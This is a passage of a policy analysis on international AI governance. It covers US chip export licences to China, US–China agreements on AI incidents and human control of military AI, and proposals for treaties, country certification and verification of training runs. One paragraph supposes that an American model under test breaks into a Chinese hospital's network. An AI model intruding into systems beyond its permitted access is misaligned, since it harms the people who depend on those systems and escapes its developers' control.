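Policy towards China is looser on paper than in practice. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House committee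 figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip were equivalent to one H100, the approved chips would add more than 40% to China's stock, enough for three or four clusters the size of the one OpenAI used for Astra.

A Commerce official told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were placing few orders because China was building up its own chip industry. The number of approved licences therefore seems to greatly overstate what China has received.

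Congress may soon remove some of the president's discretion over chip exports. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists several bills, including a Chip Security Act that would make companies track advanced chips to prevent smuggling. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation and similar chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration isn't licensing those sales now, so the ban would mainly stop the president from offering them as a concession in negotiations. None of these bills had become law by 5 December.

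### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held one formal meeting on AI risk under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed at a higher level in 2026, with three summits between Trump and Xi. At the September summit in Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

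Bessent wanted more from the next summit, in Shenzhen. He said at a dinner in New York in November that Washington hoped to build the incident channel with China and exchange standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). Shared tests would be a useful step, because a common safety standard has to start with a common measure of danger.

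The public results were more limited. After the meeting on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

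Nothing the two governments have announced limits training, requires tests before a developer uses a model internally, or restricts the release of weights. The military agreement concerns how armed forces use AI. The incident channel could still matter for weakest-link risk. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese hospital's network, for example, officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was an accident and describe how to stop the model. The channel would help less if the developer hid the accident from its own government.

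Nuclear diplomacy also began with a communications link. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972. A nine-year gap would be very long for AI, because the largest training runs would become about 500 times larger in that time even if they only doubled every year.

The next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. Their incentives still differ. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

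### Larger bodies

Wider international summits include most of the host countries but don't bind them. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States, China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia signed, though Malaysia did not. The declaration set no limits and required no inspections. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

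The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual government dialogue in August 2025. Both are limited to non-military AI and can only inform or recommend. The United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Nine countries and the EU founded a network of government AI institutes in 2024, which works on joint methods for testing models. China isn't a member of the network, and has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai.

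The two largest AI powers haven't accepted binding limits even when only the two of them met, so large memberships don't seem to be why these bodies are weak.

### Three proposals that rely on there being few hosts

Some proposals would start with the two leading hosts, others with a group of countries willing to restrict trade, and others with the countries that supply and buy the technology.

| Proposal | Who must sign | What a signatory could veto | How others would notice cheating |
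|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement that others join | The United States and China | The whole agreement, if either refuses | Satellite images, chip records, inspectors on site, informants |
| Certification of countries, with trade limits on outsiders | The United States, the main chip suppliers and at least one other large market | Chip sales to outsiders, if it makes a part with no substitute | Audits of each country's regulator, with spot checks of data centres |
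| Coalition of middle powers | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan for supply, or the EU and other large buyers for market access | Its own exports or its own market | Customs records, engineers who service the machines, tests of models on sale |

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a strict version of the US–China plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The two countries would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of Astra's total. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to monitoring. A cluster of 16 H100s could reach the training limit in about two and a half years, so a much higher cut-off would let unmonitored clusters exceed that limit fairly quickly.

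A milder agreement could let training continue but require both countries to announce large runs and submit them to common tests. Under either agreement, the United States and China could together press other countries to join by withholding American chips, Chinese rare earths and Chinese companies' open models. Those countries would have few other suppliers.

Verification would be the hard part. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a country could turn either into a weapon within weeks. By the same reasoning, inspectors would have to check a data centre at intervals shorter than a forbidden training run. The site at Abilene, Texas, could repeat Astra's run in about two weeks, so monitoring there would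 need to be nearly continuous.

Smaller hidden sites would be even harder to find. A site with about 40,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Astra's run in a year. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the chips in the United States would have missed about 145,000, and China's estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could fill 16 such sites. Inspectors enforcing an agreement could therefore catch a rushed attempt to take the lead much more reliably than a slow attempt to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability.

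In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose a new international organisation that would certify countries rather than individual companies. It would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's regulator enforces them. Members would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

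Governments already accept this arrangement in other fields. A UN agency audits national aviation regulators, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose regulators fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, lists countries with weak controls. It put the UAE on its "grey list" in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024 after reforms. The reforms are encouraging evidence that listing can change the behaviour of a host that depends on foreign business.

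Certification would suit Malaysia and the Gulf states well, since they need foreign chips and mostly serve foreign customers. It would put less pressure on China, which has a large home market and its own chips. It would barely work without the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts most of the training. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a dangerous run into a military programme, where auditors would have no right of entry.

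A coalition of middle powers could start without either of the leading states. Each of the main suppliers has something the leading states need, and the coalition could offer continued supply in exchange for safety tests or a seat in the negotiations. The suppliers could monitor their own goods fairly easily (ASML's engineers, for example, regularly visit the factories that use its machines), but they would learn little about what anyone trained on the finished chips.

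The suppliers' threats are also weak, because the leaders already have plenty of chips and the suppliers rely on American military protection. A coalition of buyers would run less risk. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada accepted the same test results, a developer would have to pass one demanding set of tests to sell in all of them. This would reduce the risks from products on sale, but not the risk of accidents before release.

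### Two rivals or twenty friends

An agreement between two rival states may be harder to reach than one among twenty allies, because allies trust each other's inspectors and have less to fear if one of them gets ahead. But an agreement among the United States and its allies would leave out at least five Chinese developers that are within about a year of the frontier. If each of those developers independently posed a 2% risk, the world's risk would be at least 9.6%, however careful everyone else became.

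Rival states have sometimes kept agreements to limit their weapons. The 1972 limits on nuclear missiles held reasonably well because American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. In the same year both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which lasted until the early 1990s. Both agreements involved the same two rivals, so the difference in visibility probably mattered a great deal. AI training falls somewhere in between, because the data centres are easy to see but the work inside them isn't.

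### A small club deciding for everyone

Countries with no frontier developer would suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack as much as the hosts would, yet most of these plans give them little say. India long regarded the nuclear suppliers as a cartel that kept technology for itself. Governments in the middle tier of the diffusion rule had a similar complaint, since Washington had ranked them without consulting them. A club could also use safety as an excuse to protect its members' commercial lead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was doing so.

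Supporters can reply that the alternative is the status quo, in which two governments and about a dozen companies make these decisions for everyone with even less outside scrutiny. A small club could also publish its entry conditions and share control. For example, the fund that helped poorer countries phase out CFCs has a committee with seven seats for developed countries and seven for developing ones.

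That reply is convincing only if the club's founders also restrain themselves. If they let inspectors into Abilene and Horinger, they would have a good case for asking Malaysia to do the same. Most of the danger would remain if they only rationed chips to newcomers, who would then have a fair grievance.

### Restrictions and rival supply chains

Chip restrictions encourage the countries they target to build their own industry, and if those countries succeeded, the United States would lose its main means of pressure. Beijing complained more broadly in July that the bills in Congress threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

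Chinese companies bought very few of the 879,000 chips that Washington approved, which complicates this objection. If restrictions were the only reason for China's drive to make its own chips, these companies should have bought heavily once Washington offered licences. Either years of controls had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, or it would have wanted its own industry anyway. In both cases, loosening the controls now would probably do little to slow the rival supply chain. Bessent thinks China is still many years behind, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

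The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this problem by making its trade restrictions conditional. A country that joined and followed the rules could trade again, so it gained little from building a separate CFC industry. Chinese companies have no comparable way to gain exemption from American chip controls. Even a Chinese developer with the world's best safety record would need a licence to rent more than about 760 H100s in Malaysia, because the requirement depends on where the company is headquartered. Washington could offer easier access in return for inspections and common tests, but the offer will be worth less to Beijing every year that Huawei's output grows.
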